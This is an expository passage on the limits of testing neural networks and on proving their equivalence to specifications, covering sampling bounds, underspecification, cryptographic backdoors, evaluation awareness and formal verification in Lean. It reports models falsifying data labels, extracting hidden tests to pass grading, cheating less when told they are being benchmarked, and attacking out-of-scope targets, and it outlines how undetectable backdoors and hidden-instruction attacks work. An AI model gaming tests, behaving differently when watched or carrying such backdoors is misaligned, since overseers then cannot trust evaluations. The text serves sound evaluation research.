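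Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can pass on one run and fail on the next, and each run counts as a separate trial. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a large language model, includes tests by the evaluation group Apollo Research. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. If Apollo had stopped after 100 runs, it would have had an 84% chance of finding no false labels, and could then have concluded only that the rate was below about 3%. When the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do, Apollo found no false labels in 20,000 runs, which puts the rate for that prompt below about 0.015%.

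### What the bound assumes

The derivation treats the tests as independent draws from one distribution, and it bounds the error rate on that distribution only. The bound applies in use only if the inputs there come from the same distribution. For example, network D returns |x| for every integer x up to 1000 and returns 1000 for every larger x. If a tester draws 10,000 integers from −1,000,000 to 999, D passes every test, and the bound is true because D's error rate on that range is 0. If users then supply integers spread evenly from 0 to 2000, D is wrong about half the time.

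Even on the right domain, the number of wrong inputs that the limit allows depends on the distribution the test inputs are drawn from. The figure of 5,000 assumes that every input is equally likely to be drawn. If a few common inputs make up nearly all the draws, a network can have an error rate below 0.03% and still be wrong on most of the domain.

Tests that resemble one another are not independent, so 10,000 variations on three scenarios are closer to three tests than to 10,000. Tests are also not independent of the network if engineers have adjusted it until it passes them. The engineers then need fresh inputs before they can apply the bound.

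The calculation also assumes that a pass means a correct output. METR (2026), another evaluation group, found this hard to ensure when it measured how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performs software tasks. In some runs the model's submissions contained code to reveal the hidden tests, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's measurement depended heavily on how it detected and counted such attempts. If the grader accepts such answers, n tests without a failure limit how often the grader rejects an answer, which may have little to do with how often the model fails to do the task.

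### Networks that tie on the test data

Trained networks are usually tested on held-out data, which are examples from the training distribution that were not used in training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many networks that do about equally well on such data. Held-out accuracy can support a claim about average performance on future data from the training distribution, but it gives no basis for choosing between these networks. In the running example, A and D do equally well on every integer from −100 to 100, so training and validating on those integers gives no reason to return A rather than D.

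D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a better-known kind of failure, caused by misleading training data. For instance, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous, and a network trained on the photographs learned to rely on the ink. One would expect a second network trained the same way to have the same defect, whereas underspecification makes such networks differ from one another. To detect underspecification, the researchers retrained networks for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator. The networks performed almost equally well on held-out data, but their performance on specially designed tests varied in every application the researchers tried.

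Later work has found the same pattern in much larger systems. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech recognition model with two billion parameters on 460 hours of recorded audiobooks, using a different seed for each of six runs. All six runs began from identical weights, so the seed could affect only such things as the order of the training data. On held-out audiobooks, the word error rates, roughly the percentage of words the model gets wrong, differed by at most 0.04 points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed that did best on the audiobooks did worst. A replication with an eight-billion-parameter model and three seeds found spreads of 0.06 points on the audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice. Training on 960 hours of more varied recordings reduced the seed's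 effect on differences between groups of speakers but did not remove it.

These results don't contradict the 3/n bound, which concerns one fixed network and one distribution, but they do affect how far a tester can generalise. For Black speakers, the group the model served worst, the six seeds differed by 4.68 points, while the usual error bar for a single run covered only 1.76. That error bar accounts for the limited number of recordings tested, but not for the differences between networks produced by retraining. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds this source of variation to comparisons between medical imaging models, which raises the amount of evidence needed to call one model better than another. Anyone who has tested a network outside its training distribution has to repeat those tests after retraining it, even if the held-out accuracy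 has not changed.

### Alterations that no efficient test can find

Someone may also have deliberately made the wrong outputs rare. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The bank can easily check the network's accuracy on held-out applications. But a dishonest company could have built in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by slightly changing the application, for example in the last digits of the amount. Ordinary applications practically never contain such a change, so random tests are very unlikely to find the backdoor.

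Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even a cleverer test cannot in general detect such a difference, if certain problems in cryptography are as hard as cryptographers believe. Their first theorem concerns a tester who can run the network on any input but cannot look inside it. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Under that assumption, whatever the training procedure, someone can alter the trained network so that no efficient tester without the secret key finds even one input on which the original and altered networks differ. (A tester is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.) Reading the weights would not help the tester find such an input either, although it might reveal that the network contains something extra.

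The second theorem covers a tester who has the complete weights and the training data and only wants to know whether the network has a backdoor. For certain training procedures, no efficient tester can tell a backdoored network from an honestly trained one. This result needs more specific assumptions. One version relies on the hardness of lattice problems, which also underlie post-quantum cryptography, and a version for ReLU networks relies on the hardness of finding a planted pattern in random data. The proofs cover only networks with a single hidden layer whose first set of weights is random and is never trained. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether it extends to networks in which gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts every layer.

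So inspecting weights may well uncover many real backdoors, but no efficient method can be guaranteed to uncover all of them. The theorem also limits certification. Suppose an honest training procedure always produced networks whose decisions no tiny change could overturn, and that someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in its output. An efficient checker that approved the honest networks would have to approve the altered ones too, since otherwise it would tell them apart. To reject the altered networks, it would have to reject nearly all the honest ones.

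The original and altered networks are still extensionally different, and a tester with unlimited time would find the difference by trying every input. The theorems rule out finding it in feasible time as the inputs get longer. They don't prevent a computer from trying every input in a domain of 16,777,216.

A little further training can also fail to disable a backdoor that the bank cannot find. Goldwasser and colleagues show that any network has a counterpart of similar size that gives the same output on every input but that gradient descent leaves unchanged. A more promising approach is to check the training instead of the finished network. The company would prove that it ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data, and the bank would supply or verify the random numbers, since tampering with those can be enough to plant a backdoor. This is expensive, and it does not help if the bank is paying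 for the company's expertise and has no procedure of its own to prescribe.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that one common kind of backdoor cannot have this protection. When the attacker influences training only through the labels on some of the examples, the hidden condition must be one that the training procedure can learn from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same procedure and obtain a network that recognises the condition about as well as the attacker's does. This does not make random testing sufficient, because the defender needs examples on which the condition holds, and Kaneko treats finding them as a separate problem.

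### Systems that recognise tests

A language model may detect from its input that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Such a model is like D, except that its behavior changes between tests and real use rather than at 1000. A tester can sample as many test inputs as time allows and still learn nothing about how the model behaves in real use.

Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding the full results of a test suite for its model Claude Haiku 4.5. The suite consisted of many variants of three extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder. The model's output often included remarks that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in the suite to represent what it would do in a real situation.

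By 2026, remarks by models about being tested were common. Apollo found them in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at one setting for reasoning effort and 50.6% at a higher one, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. A model may also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though this had so far had only modest effects on behaviour. For the later Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read internal representations to examine each transcript from its automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the evidence connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects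 that these percentages do not show in which direction the behaviour changed, or by how much.

An experiment can measure how much a model's behaviour depends on a cue that it is being tested by changing only that cue. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task with a planted opportunity to cheat and added one sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% and 53%. This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but the fivefold difference for Fable 5.2 is large enough that not cheating in an obvious test is almost no evidence that the model won't cheat elsewhere.

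Failures are also harder to interpret when a model can suspect that it is being tested. For a fixed function, one wrong output refutes extensional equality, whatever the other tests show. The UK's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises, where it sometimes attacked targets outside the permitted scope. In its reasoning, the model frequently considered that the environment might be simulated. The institute noted that if Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, these failures are much weaker evidence of what it would do in a real one.

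### Better tests

One remedy is to make the tests more like real use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had Astra produce the next step of each with simulated tools. A monitor flagged 34 responses as serious misbehaviour, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found none in the most serious category, behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/n rule, the rate of such behaviour on these kinds of tasks is below about 1 in 18,000, as far as the monitor can recognise it. The simulation was imperfect. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated cases, compared with 0.76% of the original records. Those records came from several models, so OpenAI puts more weight on another comparison, in which a judge tried to identify the real record in a pair and chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time. With a perfect simulation,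 the judge would choose it 50% of the time.

Testers can also target particular weaknesses. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of test that do this, each of which can expose D. Stratified tests report results separately for different groups of inputs, so that success on many easy cases doesn't hide failures on a few hard ones. If one group is the integers above 1000, D fails on all of it. Shifted tests draw inputs from a distribution that deliberately differs from the training distribution, for example with numbers a hundred times larger. Contrastive tests change one input and check how the output responds. Comparing the outputs for x and −x, which should be equal, exposes D at 1001. The tester can detect this error without knowing the correct answer, which is useful when nobody can write out the specification in full.

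In adversarial tests, a person or a program searches for inputs that cause failure and uses each response to choose the next attempt. OpenAI counts a model as successful in one such test only if it withstands every attempt within a fixed budget. The size of the budget matters because a model that withstands one attempt may not withstand fifteen. The security company Gray Swan tried to divert Astra from its task with instructions hidden in documents and web pages. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. A search that finds no failures shows that this attacker failed with this much effort. When the network will face attackers, that is often more relevant than a 3/n bound on the errors in the domain, which the search cannot provide because its attempts are neither random nor independent.

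### When an error rate is all that matters

Some specifications require only a low error rate. Suppose a network sorts parcels, and the contract allows it to send at most one parcel in 1,000 to the wrong depot. If the network sorts about 3,000 randomly chosen parcels without an error, this establishes at 95% confidence that it meets the limit. Proving that the network is right about every possible label would take far more work and would add nothing that the contract requires. If a few tests fail, a similar calculation applies, but it requires more tests. How the network reads the labels does not matter as long as the mix of parcels stays the same. If the depot starts to serve another country, someone has to draw a new sample.

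The required error rate should depend on how often people use the network. At 0.03%, a network that makes 10,000 decisions a day gets three wrong, and one that makes a million gets 300 wrong. That may be acceptable if each mistake means paying for a second delivery. If one mistake could be catastrophic, the tolerable rate may be too low for anyone to run enough tests to support it. Halving the limit on the error rate takes twice as many tests, and a limit of one in a billion takes about three billion tests without an error.

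The bank in Goldwasser and colleagues' example wants few wrong decisions on the applications that customers ordinarily send, and a random sample can establish that. It also wants no customer to be able to buy a key that lets them get an approval by changing a few digits. The error rate on ordinary applications is irrelevant to this second requirement, because customers who have paid for the key choose their applications to exploit it.

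## Proving agreement on every input

A network can pass ten thousand tests and still give wrong outputs on untested inputs. Proving that a network N is extensionally equal to its specification S requires showing that N(x) = S(x) for every x in the domain. Function extensionality would then imply that N and S are equal as functions, but no input-output specification requires this further conclusion.

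### Trying every input

The simplest proof for a small domain is to run the network on every input. For example, 2,001 runs prove that network D returns |x| for every integer from −1000 to 1000. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to 151 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) trained to read four integers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Running one network on all 16,777,216 possible inputs takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations, or a little over two minutes on a machine that does a trillion operations a second. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs, which means about 13,000 wrong answers per network. A network with that accuracy is not extensionally equal to the maximum function, but running it on every input gives its exact error rate, with no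 need for a confidence level.

Enumeration requires no understanding of how the network works, but each additional integer in the input multiplies the number of cases by 64. Gross and colleagues estimate that checking a network that finds the largest of twenty integers this way would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times as many as it took to train the language model GPT-3. Enumeration can never prove that network A returns |x| for every integer, because there are infinitely many integers.

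### Asking a solver for a difference

A solver can cover infinitely many inputs at once. It is a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of constraints. The usual method joins the two functions into one network, which feeds the same x to both and subtracts the outputs. The solver then looks for an x in the domain such that

```
|N(x) − S(x)| > ε
```

where ε is a tolerance that the user chooses. If the solver reports that no such x exists, N and S agree to within ε on the whole domain. Otherwise it returns an x, and anyone can confirm the difference by running both functions on it.

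Take A(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and C(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − x. What each ReLU does depends only on a sign, so the solver splits on the sign of x:

```
x ≥ 0:   A(x) = x + 0    = x       C(x) = 2x − x = x
x < 0:   A(x) = 0 + (−x) = −x      C(x) = 0 − x  = −x
```

Within each case both networks are linear, and algebra shows that the difference between their outputs is 0. The two cases therefore prove that the networks agree on every real number, including every integer.

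D differs from A by also subtracting ReLU(x − 1000). The extra unit switches on at 1000, so there are three cases. The difference A(x) − D(x) is 0 for negative x, 0 for x from 0 to 1000, and x − 1000 for x above 1000. With ε = 0.5 and x restricted to integers, the smallest solution is 1001. If the user adds the constraint that x lies between −1000 and 1000, the third case disappears and the solver proves that A and D agree on that range.

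With ε = 0, the method checks extensional equality. A positive tolerance is often more practical, because compressing a network or rounding its weights nearly always changes the outputs slightly. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) calls two networks ε-equivalent if their outputs differ by less than ε on every input in the domain. Unlike equality, ε-equivalence is not transitive. If an engineer compresses a network ten times and checks each version only against the one before, the last version can differ from the first by almost ten times ε.

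Users of a classification network usually care about which class gets the highest score. Two networks are Top-1 equivalent if they give the highest score to the same class on every input. Top-1 equivalence neither requires close scores nor follows from them. Scores of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) differ by only 0.02 in each class but rank different classes first, while (10, 0) and (1, 0) are far apart but rank the same class first.

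Proving agreement on every input requires a specification that a solver can work with. Nobody can write one for "cat photo", so most equivalence checkers compare a network that its users already trust with a smaller or faster version of it. If the checker proves that the two agree, whatever the users know about the old network's outputs also holds for the new one, which makes the same mistakes.

### How hard exact checking is

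A ReLU network with n units has at most 2^n patterns of units switched on and off, and within each pattern it is linear. An algorithm can check the patterns one by one, so it can in principle always decide whether two ReLU networks agree on every input. No algorithm can decide this for programs in general.

A network with a few hundred units can have far too many patterns to check, even though many patterns contain no inputs (D has eight patterns, but only three that matter). Finding an input on which two ReLU networks differ by more than ε is NP-complete. This means a proposed answer is quick to check, but a fast general method for finding answers would also solve every other problem whose answers are quick to check. Most complexity theorists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. Teuber and colleagues prove that finding an input that violates Top-1 equivalence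 is also NP-complete.

If two networks disagree, an input on which their outputs differ is short evidence of it, but no known kind of evidence for agreement is always short. Hard cases can arise by chance, and people can also construct them deliberately, as Goldwasser and colleagues did with their backdoors.

### Trading exactness for speed

Faster methods calculate bounds on what each unit can output and pass these through the network layer by layer. For x between −10 and 10, ReLU(x) always lies between the lines 0.5x and 0.5x + 5. So we can replace ReLU(x) by 0.5x + e, where e is an unknown number from 0 to 5. In the same way, ReLU(−x) becomes −0.5x + f. The two networks are then

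```
A(x)         =  (0.5x + e) + (−0.5x + f)  =  e + f
C(x)         =  2(0.5x + e) − x           =  2e
A(x) − C(x)  =  f − e,  which lies between −5 and 5
```

This took one pass through each network and no case split. The result is correct but loose, because the approximation treats e and f as independent when both always equal |x|/2. This is enough to prove that A and C agree to within 6, but not enough to prove that they agree to within 1.

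Such a method is sound, because agreement holds whenever the method reports it, but incomplete, because it may fail to prove an agreement that holds. The usual remedy is branch and bound, which Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*. If the bounds are too loose to prove agreement, the program runs the network on the suspected counterexample to see whether it is real. If it is not, the program chooses a ReLU, considers positive and negative inputs to it separately, and calculates new bounds for each case. For A and C, one split at x = 0 removes e and f and leaves a difference of exactly 0. In the worst case the program has to try every pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, so the number of splits depends heavily on which unit it splits first.

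The bounds also improve if the program tracks the difference between the two networks at every layer, instead of bounding each network separately and subtracting at the end. Suppose that one network multiplies a value y₁ by a weight w₁, and the other multiplies the corresponding value y₂ by w₂. Then

```
w₁·y₁ − w₂·y₂  =  w₁·(y₁ − y₂)  +  (w₁ − w₂)·y₂
```

If two networks have similar weights and a layer receives similar inputs in each, its outputs are also similar. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses two identical copies of a small network to show the benefit of tracking the difference between them. Separate bounds on each copy accumulate errors from layer to layer, but the tracked difference stays at [0, 0], which proves the copies equivalent. *SimCert* (2026) applies the same principle to networks and their compressed versions, whose weights differ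 little.

This proof about outputs relies on the two networks being similar inside. A and B have the same units in the opposite order, so units in the same position do not compute nearly the same thing. The first pair differs by ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which is x. A checker that pairs units by position therefore gains nothing from tracking differences here, even though A and B give the same output on every input. Matching the units up first would restore the advantage.

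### What equivalence checkers can handle

Teuber and colleagues built VeryDiff on this principle and compared it with α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier, which they ran on joined networks. In each comparison, the second network was a pruned version of the first, with some units or weights removed. The table shows how many equivalences each tool proved.

| Networks | Property | VeryDiff | α,β-CROWN |
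|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Outputs within ε | 150 | 121 |
| Handwritten digits | Outputs within ε | 352 | 175 |
| Particle jets at CERN | Same class when the original is confident | 77 | 18 |

On the particle-jet cases that both tools solved, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times faster. It found fewer real differences between the digit networks, 62 against the other tool's 110. The other tool is probably the better first choice for someone who suspects that a compressed network is wrong and wants to find a counterexample.

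The proofs for digits cover only small changes to particular images. Over larger regions, pruning nearly always changes some classifications, so Top-1 equivalence usually does not hold. Tracking differences also did not help with proving Top-1 equivalence. When the original network's top two scores are nearly equal, even a tiny change in the scores can change the class. Teuber and colleagues therefore require the same class only where the original network's confidence is at least some threshold δ. If that confidence is 0.9, the top score leads every other by at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, so the class cannot change unless pruning shifts the gap between two scores by more than that. This weaker property can hold over large regions, and it is nearly as useful to someone who relies on the original network only when its confidence is high. But for three of the particle-jet networks, neither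 tool could prove it for any threshold below 1 − 10^−7, which makes the guarantee very limited.

Work in 2026 has remained at this scale. Fukuda and colleagues tested their branch-and-bound tool, which is still incomplete, on 817 problems with networks for collision avoidance, small images and traffic signs. They checked global robustness, which requires that similar inputs to a single network always give similar outputs. This also involves comparing two runs, a kind of verification they call much less explored than checking one run at a time.

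For large language models, equivalence checking addresses a narrower question. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) examines whether two implementations of the same model, written in different frameworks, compute the same function. Engineers need a way to check this because comparing a few runs gives only empirical evidence, and small numerical differences can make a correct implementation look wrong. But a proof that two implementations agree does not show that the model meets any specification.

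### Shorter proofs from a network's mechanism

General-purpose checkers use a network's architecture and weights but not an explanation of how it works. Gross and colleagues tried to shorten proofs by first working out such an explanation. Their transformers have a single layer with one attention head, which takes a weighted average of information from the four input positions. The network turns this average into a score for each possible answer and returns the answer with the highest score.

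They found from the weights that the head attends more to larger integers, giving each one about 3.4 times the attention it gives the next smaller one, almost regardless of which integer comes last in the input. The head then raises the scores of the integers it attends to, in effect copying the largest. This describes the network's internal steps, but the theorem they wanted concerns only its outputs. It would state that the network is right on at least a certain share of the 16,777,216 inputs.

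"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" presents 102 proof strategies, each consisting of a program and a theorem. The program takes a network's weights and returns a number. The theorem, which people prove once, states that for any network of the same architecture, this number is never above the network's true accuracy. The theorem does not assume that the description of how the network works is correct. If the description is wrong, the program returns a low number, which is still a valid lower bound on the accuracy.

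| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The cubic proof checks only sequences with at most three different integers: the largest, the last and one other. It gets its name from the number of cases, which grows as the cube of the alphabet size however long the input is. For the input 50, 12, 31, 20, the proof checks every such sequence that uses only these integers, has 50 as its largest and ends in 20 (such as 50, 12, 12, 20 and 50, 31, 31, 20). If the network returns 50 for all of them, it must also return 50 for the original. This works because attention computes a weighted average, and mixing several wrong integers can't do more damage than the worst of them alone. The proof also assumes the worst-case order of the integers. It needs about four million times fewer operations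 than brute force.

The sub-cubic proof avoids checking even the triples. Attention depends mainly on an integer's size, so the proof can group all integers well below the largest and assume the worst case among them. If another integer is too close to the largest, the proof counts the answer as wrong.

The guarantee also depends heavily on how the proof combines worst cases. Suppose the proof needs the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can go through only two variables at a time. Adding the minimum of f to the minimum of g gives a valid but loose lower bound, because the two minima may use different values of y, which is impossible on a real input. If g depends mostly on y, adding the average of g over z to f and minimising only the small remainder separately gives a tighter bound. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof guarantees only 34.9%, with about the same amount of computation.

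Sampling is the better method if the goal is just to estimate accuracy on uniformly random inputs. Ten thousand random tests take a fraction of a second and would estimate it to within about a tenth of a percentage point. Unlike sampling, the cubic proof establishes that the network's answer is correct for every input it counts as correct. It therefore proves extensional equality on a known part of the domain, which on average makes up at least 95.3% of it. If users send some inputs more often than others, the owner can recount with different weights. The method also works for inputs too long for brute force. On the task of finding the largest of twenty integers, the cubic proof guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average in under two minutes.

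### Why unexplained noise loosens the bound

The shorter proofs guarantee less because the account of the mechanism is only approximately true. Gross and colleagues examined the matrix that determines how much attention each integer gets, given the last integer in the input. If attention depended only on the integer receiving it, one simple component would make up the whole matrix. In the trained networks this component is about 620 times as large as the next one. The account does not explain the rest of the matrix, which is small but not zero.

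Gross and colleagues call such leftovers noise, although they are fixed numbers in the weights. A proof has to hold on every input, so wherever it lacks a description of the leftovers, it has to assume their worst possible effect. If a hundred leftover terms are each either +0.01 or −0.01 and their signs are unrelated, the size of their sum is typically around 0.1, but without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for 1. Over three such steps in a row, the tenfold overestimates multiply to a thousandfold one.

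The attention matrix studied by Gross and colleagues is a product of several weight matrices. Replacing the whole product by its main component causes little error. When they simplified each factor separately, however, their bound on the product's worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. Multiplying the factors out first avoids the problem but requires the computation that the simplification was meant to save.

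Some networks fit the account better than others, which allows a check on this explanation. Among proofs of the same kind and length, the guarantee tended to be higher when the network's main component was more dominant. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case assumptions with estimates of typical behavior. That would give better numbers for larger networks, but the result would no longer be a proof about every input.

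### Networks that learn a group operation

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the same method to a task for which there were already two rival explanations of how networks perform it. Five objects can be reordered in 120 ways, and doing one reordering, x, and then another, y, has the same effect as a single reordering, written x⋆y. Mathematicians call the 120 reorderings with this operation the group S₅. The network receives x and y and must output x⋆y. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) had argued that such networks represent x and y as matrices and multiply them. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued that they instead rely on cosets, which are equal-sized blocks into which a group can be divided.

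Wu and colleagues looked more closely at how the units combine and described an idealised network in which the score of a candidate answer z depends only on

```
x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹
```

where x⁻¹ is the reordering that undoes x. This expression is the "do nothing" reordering exactly when z = x⋆y. For any other pair of inputs, the idealised network therefore produces the same 120 scores, attached to different candidates, and the correct answer always gets the same one. If the correct answer wins for one pair, it wins for all 14,400. Like the induction for 0 + n, the symmetry carries a single result to every input.

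A trained network only approximates the idealised one, so the proof also requires calculating the margin by which the correct answer wins in the idealised network, and then an upper limit on how far the trained network's scores can deviate from the idealised scores. The trained network must be right wherever the margin is larger than this limit.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks and guaranteed nothing for most of the others. A proof based on the coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network. The time saved is small here, but it grows with the size of the group.

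Brute force gave an average accuracy of 100%, so the failed proofs did not reveal any wrong outputs. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of the networks worked differently from the explanation, because a vector that should have been constant varied from unit to unit or some of the required units were missing. A user who cares only about outputs can ignore this and run brute force, but for someone who wants to know the mechanism, the failed bound was a useful warning that the explanation might not describe the network.

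A poor bound is weaker evidence against an explanation than a good bound is in favour of one. Wu and colleagues point out that turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and that they may have made the coset proof more pessimistic than necessary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe the two earlier mechanisms as inconsistent with each other and recommend compact proofs as a promising way to judge such disputes. But Wu and colleagues prove that the structure they found implies the pattern each earlier team had noticed in the weights, and that, for a single unit, the two patterns together are equivalent to that structure.

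Both studies required people to write a new proof for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how one could generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the first network's activations at many layers as combinations of a few features. The proof follows the error in this description from layer to layer:

```
error after a layer  ≤  K · (error before it)  +  new error in the layer
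```

Here K limits how much the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 10, an error of 0.01 can grow to 100 after four layers, so compounding noise is again a problem. For a language model with 33 million parameters that writes short stories, the method gives a meaningful bound for a single layer of a certain kind but none for the whole model. Part of the new error arises because several features act on the same unit. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest feature's average share at a unit from 30% to 60%, and the description stayed almost as accurate. That makes the approach more plausible for larger models, but nobody has yet used it to prove anything useful about a larger model's outputs.

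### What a machine-checked proof covers

If a proof assistant accepts a proof that a network meets its specification, the result covers only the statement as written and the network as the formal model describes it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the intended one.

Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) defines what looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. This mistake would do little harm, since Lean would reject any proof of a false statement. A mistake that leaves the statement true is more dangerous. Suppose an engineer means to prove that N(x) = |x| for every integer x but writes "for every natural number x". The network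 ReLU(x) would then pass, even though it returns 0 for every negative input.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, report a similar mistake by an AI system that translates informal mathematics into Lean. The system was given the deliberately false step "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51" (the correct value is 45), and it declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the condition can never hold and the false step becomes provable. A network specification would become provable in the same way if it began with a condition that no input meets.

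A correct proof can also be published with a claim it doesn't prove. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, in about 38 of these the code does not contain a statement of the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who sees that a proof "is checked in Lean" could easily assume so. Readers can check only by reading the formal statement, which can be hard if it rests on thousands of lines of definitions.

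The formal model of the network can be wrong too. Most proofs about networks treat the weights and activations as real numbers, but computers round. A and C are equal on all real numbers, but suppose a chip stores every value as an 8-bit integer and replaces anything above 127 by 127. To compute C(100), it stores 2·100 as 127, then subtracts 100 and returns 27, while A(100) is still 100. The case split on the sign of x still proves that the real-number functions are equal, but the chip computes different functions.

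Ordinary floating-point arithmetic causes subtler differences, because the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give the example of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53. In double precision with rounding downwards, the computer loses the 1 in the first addition and returns 0, but it returns 1 if it subtracts first. Parallel hardware may use a different order on every run. They constructed networks that use such effects to detect where they are running and then change their classifications. These networks misled every verifier tested, including ones that carefully account for rounding in their own calculations, because those verifiers still bound the output of the real-valued network. More precise calculation during verification does not help, because the deployed network still rounds.

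Gross and colleagues leave the gap between real and floating-point numbers to future work. For the small networks in their study, an honest developer would expect the gap to matter only on inputs where two scores are almost tied. It matters much more if the supplier may be dishonest, or if the specification requires exact equality.

One way to close the gap is to put the actual arithmetic into the formal model. *EquivFusion* (2026) compares a specification written in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, with a chip's list of logic gates. With 8-bit inputs and outputs, the solver proved that the two agree. When the developers extended the outputs to 32 bits, the solver found that the two disagreed. Testing every input on the deployed machine also avoids the gap, because it runs the real arithmetic, provided the machine always performs the operations in the same order.

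## Reducing a network and its specification to a common form

One way to check a network against its specification is to try to simplify both to the same expression. If every step preserves the outputs, success proves that the two agree on every input, without comparing their outputs directly. Definitional equality works this way, but allows only the type theory's fixed computation rules. For networks, those rules do little more than run the network on given numbers, so finding a useful common form requires choosing additional rules.

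### Networks as terms

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a library for writing, running and verifying neural networks in Lean. The library represents an array of numbers as a function from indices to numbers and includes the array's shape in its type, so Lean rejects layers with incompatible shapes. Users can interpret one definition of a network over exact real numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers or intervals. The proofs do not cover fast GPU routines, which are explicitly marked as interfaces. *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines* (2025) covers two older kinds of network in Lean.

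A small example on the integers shows what reduces. Lean represents an integer either as a natural number n or as −(m + 1), where m is a natural number. ReLU then needs two rules:

```
ReLU(n)         ⇒  n
ReLU(−(m + 1))  ⇒  0
```

Network A is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On the input −3, A reduces to 3, so refl proves A(−3) = 3. If x is a variable, neither ReLU rule matches and both units are stuck. In a deeper network, every later unit is also stuck because its input depends on the units before it. The normal form of a network on a variable input is therefore little more than the network with its definitions written out.

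Splitting on the sign of x helps, but not completely. For a negative input, A reduces as follows:

```
A(−(m + 1))  ⇒  0 + (m + 1)  ⇒  (0 + m) + 1
```

Lean's rules for addition do not reduce 0 + m to m, so this case still needs a proof by induction. The positive case gives (n + 1) + 0, which reduces to n + 1. For B, which has the same units in the opposite order, the negative case reduces and the positive case does not.

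The wording of the specification matters just as much. *Graphical Piecewise-Linear Algebra* (2021), which develops a diagram language for piecewise-linear functions, includes the identity ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2, which rearranges to |x| = 2·ReLU(x) − x. If an engineer defines |x| this way, network C is definitionally equal to the specification and network A is not. Defining |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) reverses the result.

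### Why trained weights do not reduce to a readable specification

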